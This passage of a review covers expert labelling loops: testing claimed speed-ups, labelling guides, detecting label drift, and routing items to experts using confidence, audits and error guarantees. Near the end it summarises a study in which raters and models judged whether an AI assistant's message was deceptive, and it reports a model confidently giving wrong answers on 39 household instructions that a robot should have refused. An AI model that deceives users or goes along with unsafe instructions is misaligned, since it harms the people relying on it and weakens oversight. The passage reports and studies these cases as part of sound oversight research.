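The filter might also explain part of the difference. When the team trained on unfiltered live labels, both search scores and the citation score matched those of the models trained on offline labels to three decimal places. An exact match on three measures is strange and could be a copying error. If the figures are right, live labels gave no advantage in search until the team removed the bad ones, and a similar filter might have improved the offline labels too.

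The live annotations matched the agents' behaviour better. For document relevance, agreement between the annotation and the reply sent to the customer was 92%, compared with 44% in the old workflow. But agents who label their own cases are likely to be consistent with their own replies, whether or not they are right.

Human judgements are stronger evidence that the system as a whole improved. People shown pairs of replies in random order preferred the retrained model's 60% of the time and the existing model's 33%. Adoption of the suggestions also rose by 4.5%. Neither comparison included the model trained on offline labels.

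In another experiment, agents labelled about 2,000 cases either during the conversation or after it. The delay made little difference to three of the four kinds of annotation, but for missing knowledge, agreement was 76.5% during the conversation and 63.9% afterwards, apparently because agents forget what they had to look up. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing knowledge immediately when customers can wait briefly, and leaving the other three kinds until later.

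### A test for a claimed speed-up

A fair comparison between aided and unaided labelling meets five conditions:

1. Both methods cover the same items.
2. The same experts use both methods, or chance decides who uses which.
3. The finished labels are equally good, according to blind labels or to judges who don't know which method produced them.
4. The times include checking and correcting the model's output.
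5. The cost of building the model is stated.

*Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) came closest to meeting all five. At Meta, the researchers randomly divided 46 trained annotators into two groups to answer the same questions about 1,187 comments on social media posts. One group saw a fine-tuned model's answers already selected. That group was 12% faster, saving about 3 seconds per comment (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 5.7 seconds). Accuracy, measured against labels from more experienced auditors, was 96.5% with the model and 96.3% without it. The researchers don't state what the model cost to build.

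In a second experiment, annotators wrote answers to questions about images, and those who could ask a model for a draft took 23% longer. The drafts often ran to several paragraphs, which the annotators had to read and check. Auditors who didn't know which answers came from annotators with access to the model rated the two sets about equally.

The table applies the test to each study. Wang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues studied assistance without a retraining loop.

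| Study | Reported saving | Conditions met | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Over 85% in the last round | 5, for the initial model | Different items and annotators; no blind quality check; unclear whether the radiologist's review counts |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 92% | None shown | No timed comparison |
| Huang and colleagues | 80% of one proofreading task | 1 | Time calculated, not measured; 10% of matches lost |
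| Zhao and colleagues | Updates in weeks, not three months | None shown | Labelling time not compared; test labels came from the loop |
| Wang and colleagues | 12% | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Cost of the model |
| Dong and colleagues | About 30% for novices, none for the radiologist | 2 and 4 | Reference outlines began as a model's masks |

None of the six passes. The SAM 3 timings don't pass either, because Carion and colleagues inferred the quality of the finished labels instead of measuring it.

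Large savings on outlines are plausible, even though Ma and colleagues' exact percentages are not reliable. The best comparison in the table, by Wang and colleagues, has one of the smallest savings, but their annotators needed less than half a minute per comment, and a model can't save much of that when they still have to read the post. Outlining a lesion takes almost nine minutes, most of it drawing. In Bassi and colleagues' timings, which meet the first two conditions, a radiologist also worked several times as fast when correcting a model's masks.

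A team can run a fair comparison on a small sample. *Astra* (2026), a study of software that drafts radiology reports, used 40 chest scans and 40 abdominal scans. Each radiologist wrote reports for half of a set with the software and half without it, then swapped the halves after a two-week break. Senior radiologists scored all the reports without knowing which were written with the software. The same design would work for labels. At the speed measured in Ma and colleagues' study, labelling 40 CT lesions by hand would take each expert about six hours.

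## Defining the labels and detecting changes in their meaning

A team can only measure progress from round to round if the labels keep the same meaning. If experts start counting faint shadows as tumours in round 3, the model's score will change even if the model doesn't. The team therefore needs to write a labelling guide before the first round and regularly check that experts still apply it the same way.

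### Before the first round

Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, describe a procedure for labelling texts that would work equally well for images:

1. Write a draft guide with a short definition of each label. Include an "I don't know" option, so that nobody has to force an unclear item into the wrong category.
2. Have at least two experts label the same 40 to 50 items blind.
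3. Calculate kappa and discuss the disagreements.
4. Revise the guide, for example by adding or merging categories.
5. Have the same experts label again, and repeat the process until they agree well enough. Two rounds are usually sufficient. Boudoua and colleagues call a kappa of 0.6 acceptable but recommend at least 0.8.

It is best to use new items for the second round, because experts will remember the answers to the ones they have just discussed.

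Trial labelling exposes gaps in the labelling guide that few people would anticipate. The annotators of *PrionNER* (2026), a set of labelled medical texts about prion disease, at first didn't label "brain" as an anatomical location or "died" as a complication, but the final guide includes both.

Agreement between annotators can rise because the guide has improved, or only because the same few people have got used to each other. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) tested this with three versions of a guide. Kappa among the original annotators rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and then 0.52. A new group, who hadn't taken part in the earlier discussions, then labelled the same items and reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. The guide therefore probably accounts for much of the gain, although the new group also got more practice with each version.

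Once the guide is stable, experts can label the reference set blind. The reference set shouldn't include the trial items, because the team used them to write the guide. The team should keep each expert's original answer as well as the agreed one. PrionNER's developers didn't keep the two annotators' separate labels for the training texts, so they couldn't compare the annotators afterwards.

### Unclear rules and real disagreement

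Two experts may label the same item differently because the guide is unclear, because one of them made a mistake, or because both labels are plausible. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for the third kind of difference, which can arise when an item is ambiguous or has several correct answers.

Low agreement at the start is weak evidence that experts really differ, so it makes sense to fix the labelling guide first. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.018 on the first set of texts, hardly better than chance, and 0.454 after two revisions of the guide. One annotator's errors were concentrated towards the end of each set, which suggested tiredness rather than a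 different point of view, and the researchers left that person out of the final labelling.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) also began with about 50 trial items and treated any disagreement that remained after the revisions as real. One reason it gives is that five annotators chose five different labels only about 1% of the time, and an unclear guide would have scattered their answers more. This argument is weak because a rule with two natural readings would split five annotators three to two.

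Asking experts for their reasons is a better test for labelling errors. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by it.

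Across 500 items, 129 of the 878 different labels failed this test. The other 749 average 1.5 per item, so many items still had more than one defensible answer. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the figure would be lower for ordinary data. Some annotators may also have given up a sound minority view after reading the others' reasons. The two stages took about 41 hours per annotator, or 20 minutes of combined work per item, so most teams would have time to do this only for disputed items.

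The reasons also suggest what to do next. If two radiologists read the same rule differently, the rule needs rewording. If they cite conflicting rules, the guide needs to state which takes priority. If they agree on the rules but see different things in the scan, editing the guide further won't help.

In that last case, the team should keep both answers, just as Meta kept all three annotators' versions in the SAM 3 benchmark. The team needs only one answer when any convention would work as long as it is applied consistently.

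Forcing a single answer on disputed items can hide differences in skill. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) compared a model with dermatologists on cases that a panel of three specialists had also diagnosed. A diagnosis counted as correct if it was among the top three suggestions. The dermatologists scored 92% and the model 82% on clinic cases where the panel was unanimous. On the 41% of cases where all three panel members disagreed, the dermatologists scored 62% and the model 63%. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the reference answer is uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. Teams should therefore report scores for agreed and disputed items separately.

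### Why labels drift

People often don't know exactly what they want from a label until they have seen examples. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine industry practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of these two admitted giving bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones.

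Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never become fully stable, because they depend on the outputs people see. A new model could therefore change them again. Their study can't establish this, since participants used the tool for at most 40 minutes and had no tested guide to start from.

Later studies differ on whether such changes are improvements. In *iRULER* (2026), people who applied their own writing criteria to sample texts found and fixed flaws in the criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people grading chatbots became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and they often confused one criterion with another. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the possibility that people just fit their criteria to the outputs they see, and reports that language models do this too. This would be a problem in a loop, because a guide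 written around one model's errors may work poorly for the next model.

The meaning of a label can also shift through practice alone. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people labelled dialogues for techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. They applied almost the same number of labels to those 30 both times (1,821 and then 1,816), but on average kept only 65% of their original labels. Some of the changes were ordinary inconsistency. However, they used "liking" 25% less often, and their most common switch was from "liking" to a more specific technique, which suggests that its meaning had narrowed. Models trained on the later labels did slightly better, so this shift may have been an improvement.

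Changing annotators can have a larger effect. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), an annotator who joined in the third round marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. New experts should label some reference items and discuss any differences before they label new items.

Editing the guide changes the meaning of labels on purpose, but it can also cause new errors. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) tested revisions on ten documents, with a language model as the annotator. The first revision cut one common type of error from seven cases to one, but revisions also introduced new false positives. A team should therefore test an edit on a broad set of items, not just the ones that prompted it.

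The model's suggestions can also bias experts towards its labels. If experts keep accepting the model's outlines in borderline cases, those outlines become the standard for such cases, and retraining reinforces them. This drift is easy to miss because the written guide stays the same.

### Drift or a change in the data?

Suppose the share of scans labelled "tumour" rises from 20% to 25%. The experts may have become less strict, or the hospital may be sending in more patients with tumours. Labels on new scans fit both explanations, so to tell which is right, the experts can relabel old scans. Those scans haven't changed, so if the experts now label more of them "tumour", they have become less strict.

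The objects a label describes can change even when the label stays the same. Carion and colleagues warn that the objects labelled "smartphone" in their data may one day look nothing like the smartphones then in use. The old labels would still be correct, and the team would only need to add newer examples.

A change in the data can also cause label drift. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. Students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed them, and missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. All the images came from the same pool of 300, so harder images are unlikely to explain the difference. A majority vote of seven students did no better in the 10% condition,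 because most of them tended to make the same mistake.

Rarity can also make people less strict. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, the direction of the shift can depend on whether people are told after each image if they were right. If a screening programme's patients become healthier, its labels might therefore drift in either direction.

### Checking for drift each round

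The basic method is to have experts relabel the same items in every round:

1. Choose a fixed set of items from the reference set, including some borderline ones.
2. In each round, mix them in with new items that the experts are also labelling blind, so that the repeats don't stand out. Keep the usual share of positives, since an unusual mix could itself change how strict the experts are.
3. Record the expert, the date and the guide version with every label.
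4. Compare each expert's labels with the same expert's earlier labels and with those of colleagues.

| Result on the fixed items | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Labels are stable, but the mix of labels on new items changes | The incoming data changed |
| One expert's labels change, or a newcomer's differ | That person reads the guide differently |
| Most experts' labels change in the same direction under the same guide | Shared drift, possibly towards the model's reading |
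| Labels change after an edit, on the items it covers | The new guide |

*Consistency is Key* (2023) argues for measuring annotators' agreement with themselves over time, and found that language-processing studies rarely report it. Since nobody is perfectly consistent, the direction in which annotators change their labels matters more than how often they change them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of contrasting phrases in research papers, shows how to check the direction. Its two annotators labelled 80 items again without being told they were repeats. One changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it. The other changed two to "annoying" and none away from it.

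Without drift, a label is equally likely to change in either direction, so McNemar's test treats each change as a coin toss. A split of three to four is unremarkable, and two changes will go in the same direction half the time. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on 2026 papers had risen from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, but with only two changes, the test could neither confirm nor rule out drift. Even if every change is in the same direction, it takes at least six to get a p-value below 0.05. Including many borderline items makes drift more likely to produce that many changes.

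Tiredness can also look like drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identified 18 people in a photo-labelling project whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Projects should therefore spread repeats across the session.

Teams should also calculate agreement between experts separately for each round. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their overall agreement (kappa) was 0.76, which is excellent on the scale the paper used, but it fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement.

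Timing mattered much more. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Near-perfect agreement on a subjective task might also mean that the students were talking to each other, although they were supposed to work independently. Even so, having experts label shared items at around the same time is sensible.

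High agreement between experts doesn't rule out drift, because their labelling can change in the same way. In *MultiOrg* (2024), when two annotators relabelled images of organoids (small clumps of lab-grown tissue), their styles had become more alike. The researchers suspect that they had exchanged tips. Only a comparison with the earlier labels could reveal the shift.

It helps to decide in advance how much change is too much. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets such limits for language models that label text, and checks the models against a frozen set of human labels after each update. From a starting kappa of 0.61, a fall of 0.03 passes and a fall of 0.08 triggers a warning, though on a small set chance alone could cause a fall of 0.08.

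### When the score falls but the model hasn't changed

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 yes-or-no items right, a score of 90%. The team then revises the guide, and the correct label flips on 16 items. The model had 12 of these right and 4 wrong. Each flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the number of right answers is now:

180 − 12 + 4 = 172

The score falls to 172 / 200, or 86%, although the model's answers are exactly the same.

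The old model scored 90% under the old guide but scores 86% under the new one. If the team retrains it on labels that follow the new guide and it scores 88% under that guide, retraining has gained two points. The model may seem to have got worse if the team compares 88% with 90%, because those scores use different guides.

To make this comparison, a team needs to store every model's answers on the reference set. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models on Australian clinical policy, corrected its reference answer on acute rheumatic fever to match the current guideline, then rescored the stored replies without running any of the 28 models again. It numbers each release and warns readers not to compare scores across versions with different scoring.

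### Redoing old labels

After a guide edit, experts should first relabel every reference item that the edit could affect, because every score depends on the reference set. For the training labels, the team can start by estimating how many are out of date. In the example above, 16 of 200 labels (8%) flipped. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 would contain about 800 outdated labels, and the model would be learning both the old and new meanings of the label.

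Some affected labels are easy to find. For example, a text search would locate every "brain" in the PrionNER articles. *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a set of labelled clinical trial summaries, made three changes to its guide after labelling was finished, including a rule about when an outcome should include the words "from baseline". It then revised 500 summaries to match.

When a rule changes, the team can look up every item that relied on it if annotators recorded the rule behind each label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method in which annotators choose the rule that applies to each item, and researchers convert the rules into labels afterwards. This is slower, as annotators took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 when they chose labels directly. The team also can't use the recorded rules to find items that need a new label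 because of a newly added rule.

If the experts have drifted without any edit to the guide, the team must either write the new meaning into the guide and redo the older labels, or return to the old meaning and redo the labels made since the last check that showed no drift.

A model can help find suspect labels. *Digital Guardians* (2025) ran GPT-4o three times on a test set of German newspaper comments labelled for hate speech. Where the model's majority answer differed from the existing label, three annotators relabelled the comment blind. They agreed with the model's answer in about 64% of these cases, and the share of comments labelled as hate speech rose from 20.7% to 25.2%.

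*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to MedCalc-Bench, a test of whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had helped produce the original labels. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer five times without seeing the existing label, and generally accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed. At least 27% of the 1,047 test labels appeared to be wrong or to belong to questions with no valid answer. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10.

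When Ye and colleagues rescored four recent models' answers against the corrected labels, accuracy rose by 16 to 23 percentage points. Part of that rise may be misleading, because Gemini supplied most of the corrections and the other models may share some of its mistakes.

These projects mainly corrected errors, but the same search can find labels that a new guide has made outdated. The model needs to be given the new guide or trained on labels that follow it, since a model trained on the old labels will tend to reproduce them. Experts should also relabel a random sample of the items where the model's label matches the existing one. Otherwise nobody will notice the mistakes that the model and the old labels share, and every correction will move the reference set closer to the model's output.

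## Choosing which items an expert sees

Experts usually don't have time to label every item in a loop, even when a model speeds them up. Routing means deciding, for each item, whether to keep the model's label or have an expert label it. A team can route items in four basic ways, and most loops combine them.

| Experts label | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | Experts have a chance to catch every error | Saves no expert labels |
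| Items the model is unsure of | Expert time goes where errors are most common | Misses confident errors |
| Items on which several models disagree | Works without a confidence score | Misses errors that the models share |
| A random share | Shows how often the model is wrong | Most of the items are ones the model got right |

Having experts label everything makes sense for the seed labels, the reference set and small projects. In a project with 400 scans, like the kidney cancer study, a random sample large enough to measure the model's errors would use up much of the set, so routing only some scans to experts could save little work.

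### Confidence, calibration and ranking

A model's confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely its label is to be right. An image classifier computes a probability for each category, and a team can use the highest as the confidence. A team can ask a language model for its confidence, or have it answer several times and count how often the answers agree. An item goes to an expert if the model's confidence is below a set value, called the routing threshold.

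A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on 80% of the items it labels with a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure is expected calibration error. A team groups items by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model labels 50 items with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% right, then labels another 50 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

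Routing depends more on ranking, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose two models each label 100 items and get 80 right:

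- Model A gives every item a confidence of 0.8. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence can't help a team find the 20 errors.
- Model B gives the right answers 0.99 and the wrong ones 0.95. It is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is 1. An expert who labels its 20 least confident items will correct every error.

Teams often recalibrate a model by replacing each confidence score with the accuracy they measured at that score. This barely changes the order of the items, so it can't fix poor ranking. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), recalibration cut one confidence measure's calibration error from 0.063 to 0.034, but its AUROC, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.804 to 0.809.

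Recalibrating a model's confidence separately for different kinds of item can change the order in which experts see them. If the model is overconfident about X-rays from one hospital and underconfident about those from another, separate corrections move the first hospital's X-rays up the experts' queue.

### Uncertain items as training data

A team may send experts the items a model is unsure about, either to correct the labels on those items or to improve the model. Choosing items to improve the model is called active learning, and uncertainty sampling is the form of it that picks the items the model is least sure about. The evidence that uncertainty sampling beats random selection is mixed.

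*probly* (2026) compared many ways of measuring uncertainty. On tabular data, most did no better than a plain model trained on randomly chosen items. The best strategy was margin sampling, one of the simplest, which picks items where the model's two most likely answers have nearly equal probabilities. But *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review, cites a comparison of seven strategies on environmental sound recordings in which margin sampling was the only one that never beat random selection.

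Uncertainty sampling is least reliable on items unlike the training data, which may be the items a team most wants help with. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested models that predict the energy of chemical compounds. When compounds containing fluorine were left out of the initial training data, selecting new training examples by any of the uncertainty measures tested worked no better than selecting them at random.

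A team that wants to use uncertainty sampling should compare it with several runs of random selection on its own data. The biodiversity review notes that published results for random selection differ by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings, so a single unlucky random run could make any strategy look good.

### Items on which models disagree

In *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2025) had three small language models label each text by majority vote. Their disagreement score is:

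1 − (number of models giving the most common label / number of models)

The score is 0 if all three agree, 1/3 if two agree, and 2/3 if all give different labels. Items that reach a chosen score go to a large language model or a person. Once 2,000 of these items have accumulated, the system fine-tunes the small models on the reviewed labels.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the reviewer, the system labelled the sentiment of short texts with 73.1% accuracy, and about 26% of the texts needed review. With people as reviewers, accuracy rose to 81.8%. If people reviewed a similar share and made no mistakes, all the remaining errors were in unreviewed texts, about a quarter of which were mislabelled. Some of the reference labels may also have been wrong, but agreement between the small models still seems to have been weak evidence that a label was right.

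Larger models also share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all failed the same 6 of 46 hard science questions, and the models were often confident when they shared a wrong answer. The sample was small, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in much larger samples, with more overlap between more accurate models. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to send an item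 to an expert, but items on which the models agree are still worth checking.

### Why a random share must remain

Suppose a model labels 10,000 items, and experts label the 2,000 on which it is least confident. If 3% of the other 8,000 labels are wrong, the dataset contains 240 errors that no expert will see.

To estimate how often the model makes these errors, the team needs experts to label a random sample of items, called an audit sample. If experts label a random 5% of the 8,000 confident items, or 400 items, they can expect to find about 12 errors. Each represents about 20 errors in the whole group, which gives an estimate of 240. Experts should label the audit sample blind, like the reference set.

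*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for adjusting the routing threshold as labels arrive. The team chooses what share of the model's errors may escape review, say 10%. An expert reviews every item below the threshold and a random share of the rest, say 5%. The threshold then moves whenever the expert finds an error:

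- If the error was below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly, by 0.1 of a step.
- If it was in the random share, the threshold rises by 17 steps, so more items go to the expert.

The second move is much larger because each error in the random share represents about 20 errors, most of which nobody saw. Without the random share, the expert would find errors only below the threshold, and each of those errors would lower the threshold. The system would send fewer and fewer items for review, no matter how many high-confidence errors the model made.

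Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape, in expectation, differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / *n*

where η is the step size, γ is the random share and *n* is the expected number of errors the model makes. With a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 errors, a random share of 5% keeps the result within 4 percentage points of the target. A share of 1% guarantees only 12 points.

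This guarantee needs no assumptions about the data or the quality of the confidence scores, and it still holds if the model changes during labelling, as it does in a loop. But it assumes that the expert corrects every error in the items reviewed, so it would be weaker if the expert relied too much on the model.

### Probably approximately correct labelling

A team with a fixed set of items can choose its threshold once. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method that limits the error rate of the finished dataset. The team sets the highest error rate it will accept, ε, and the highest probability it will accept of exceeding that rate, α. If both are 5%, the method guarantees at least a 95% probability that no more than 5% of the final labels are wrong.

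The method uses uncertainty scores, where a higher score means less confidence:

1. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible threshold, the team uses the sample to estimate what share of the whole dataset would be wrong if the model's labels stood up to and including that uncertainty. It then calculates an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true share will exceed with a probability of at most α.
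4. The threshold is the lowest uncertainty score at which this bound is above ε.
5. Experts label every item at or above the threshold. The model's labels stand for the rest, except where the sample already supplies an expert label.

#### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gives each an uncertainty score of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. Experts label a random 500. With *p* as the share of the sample that is wrong up to a given score, a simple formula for the upper bound is:

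*p* + 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 500)

| Uncertainty | Items | In the sample | Wrong in the sample | Wrong up to this score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,000 | 150 | 5 | 5 (1.0%) | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | 75 | 5 | 10 (2.0%) | 3.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,500 | 75 | 6 | 16 (3.2%) | 4.5% |
| 0.4 | 1,500 | 75 | 9 | 25 (5.0%) | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 125 | 35 | 60 (12.0%) | 14.4% |

The bound first exceeds 5% at a score of 0.4, so that is the threshold. Experts label the 4,000 items that score 0.4 or 0.5. They have already labelled 300 of the others as part of the sample, for a total of 4,300. The team needs 57% fewer expert labels, and the estimated error rate falls from 12% to about 3%.

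#### Why the guarantee holds

The method tests many thresholds, but only one of these tests matters, so additional tests don't add to the risk of a mistake as they normally would. The true share of wrong labels can only grow as the team accepts more uncertain items, so there is a lowest score at which that share exceeds ε. The method can fail only if it sets its threshold above that score, which requires the upper bound there to be too low. This happens with probability at most α.

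The proof doesn't require the uncertainty scores to be any good. If they are poor, the method sends more items to experts and saves less. It does rely on three other conditions:

- The expert labels count as correct. If experts make mistakes, the guarantee covers agreement with the experts, not the truth.
- The sample must be random, or the team must correct for the way it was drawn.
- The model's labels and scores must stay fixed. After retraining, the team needs a new sample for the next batch.

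The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole, including the expert labels, which count as correct. In the worked example, the error rate estimated from the sample is 3.2% for the dataset but 5.3% for the labels accepted from the model. The difference can be much larger when the model labels only a few items.

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) limits the error rate among the accepted labels instead. Its method, Conformal Labeling, accepts a new label only if its uncertainty is unusually low compared with that of labels known to be wrong. With a 5% target on a set of hard mathematics problems, 4.7% of the accepted answers were wrong. The limit is guaranteed on average over many runs, so a single run can exceed it. The method suits a team that plans to use the accepted labels separately, for example as training data.

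#### Reported savings

Candès and colleagues tested their method on datasets that already had expert labels, with ε and α both set to 5%. They ran each test 1,000 times and compared the method with a fixed rule that sends an expert every item with an uncertainty of at least 0.1. Each error rate given for their method is the 95th percentile across runs.

| Task | Model's error rate alone | Expert labels saved | Error rate | Saved by the fixed rule | Error rate of the fixed rule |
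|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% | 18% | 3.0% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% | 50% | 7.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% | 63% | 10.1% |
| Objects in photographs | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% | 60% | 3.2% |

The fixed rule did slightly better on two tasks but exceeded the 5% limit on the other two. A team using it would have to check a random sample to know which had happened.

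Ranking also affects how many expert labels a model saves. The models for photographs and headlines had similar error rates, but the photograph model saved twice as many labels, probably because its errors were more concentrated among its uncertain labels.

The 14% saving on news articles is less attractive than it looks, because all the errors were in the small part of the dataset that the model labelled. In the worse runs, roughly a fifth to a third of the model's accepted labels were wrong, depending on how much it labelled. The dataset met its target mainly because experts had labelled most of it.

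On this task, recalibrating GPT-4o's uncertainty separately for five groups of news sources raised the saving from about 14% to 17%. Adding a second language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raised it to 42%, although neither model alone saved more than 14%. To combine the models, Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between their labels for each article and to estimate a new uncertainty score. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably save more.

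The router was trained to reduce the number of expert labels, not to pick the more accurate model. These goals can conflict, because if a model were always right but always unsure, every item it labelled would still go to an expert.

### How often people can correct a model

The methods above treat the expert as always right. Two 2026 studies looked at what happens when both people and models make mistakes. Their human raters were paid online workers, not specialists, so the results are only a rough guide to a loop with radiologists.

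For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive and whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Three raters judged each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The table compares the human answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

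| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of items that the raters get right and the model gets wrong, here 12.7%. The risk is the share that the raters get wrong and the model gets right, here 15.5%. A perfect router would pick the right answer whenever either the raters or the model had it, so it would score the model's 65.3% plus the 12.7% opportunity, or 78.0%.

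Pairing a model with the raters was also more useful than pairing it with a second model. A perfect router choosing between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9% on the test items, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with the raters. The raters were slightly less accurate than either model, but their mistakes overlapped less with the models' mistakes.

The routers that Shi and colleagues tested captured almost none of this opportunity. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method and human-model pairing, each with up to three routing rules. Even when they chose the best rule after seeing the test results, the routers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human or the model alone. With all the test questions pooled, the best routers for Sonnet and unaided raters scored about 0.9 points higher than Sonnet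 alone.

The confidence scores ranked answers poorly, which explains much of this. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, Gemini's had 0.68, and the raters' confidence, measured by their agreement, had only 0.64. Some routers had effectively stopped routing. One always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 questions on which the raters could have corrected Gemini.

The confident errors were concentrated in the safety tasks. On 39 household instructions that a robot should have refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, while the raters answered correctly. A router based on agreement between repeated answers kept Sonnet's wrong answer on all 39.

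#### Help that removes the useful corrections

Shi and colleagues also had raters judge the items with help from a model. In one version, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without its confidence. The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), but on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The opportunity therefore shrank from 12.7% of all items to about 7%.

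A version in which Gemini split the task into smaller questions had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. There is no record that the researchers assigned raters to the conditions at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. Still, the pattern matches the mammogram study. If an item goes to an expert because the model may be wrong, showing the expert the model's answer can undo the benefit of asking them.

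#### Where confidence carried no signal

A May 2026 study by Xu and colleagues covered 1,886 items on subjects such as science, fact-finding and deception. GPT-5 mini answered each question 20 times. On the 952 test items used for routing, the model scored 68.9% and the raters 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. The best router scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the model alone. That gain is too small to distinguish from chance. An earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking found a gain of 1.6 points from combining people and a model.

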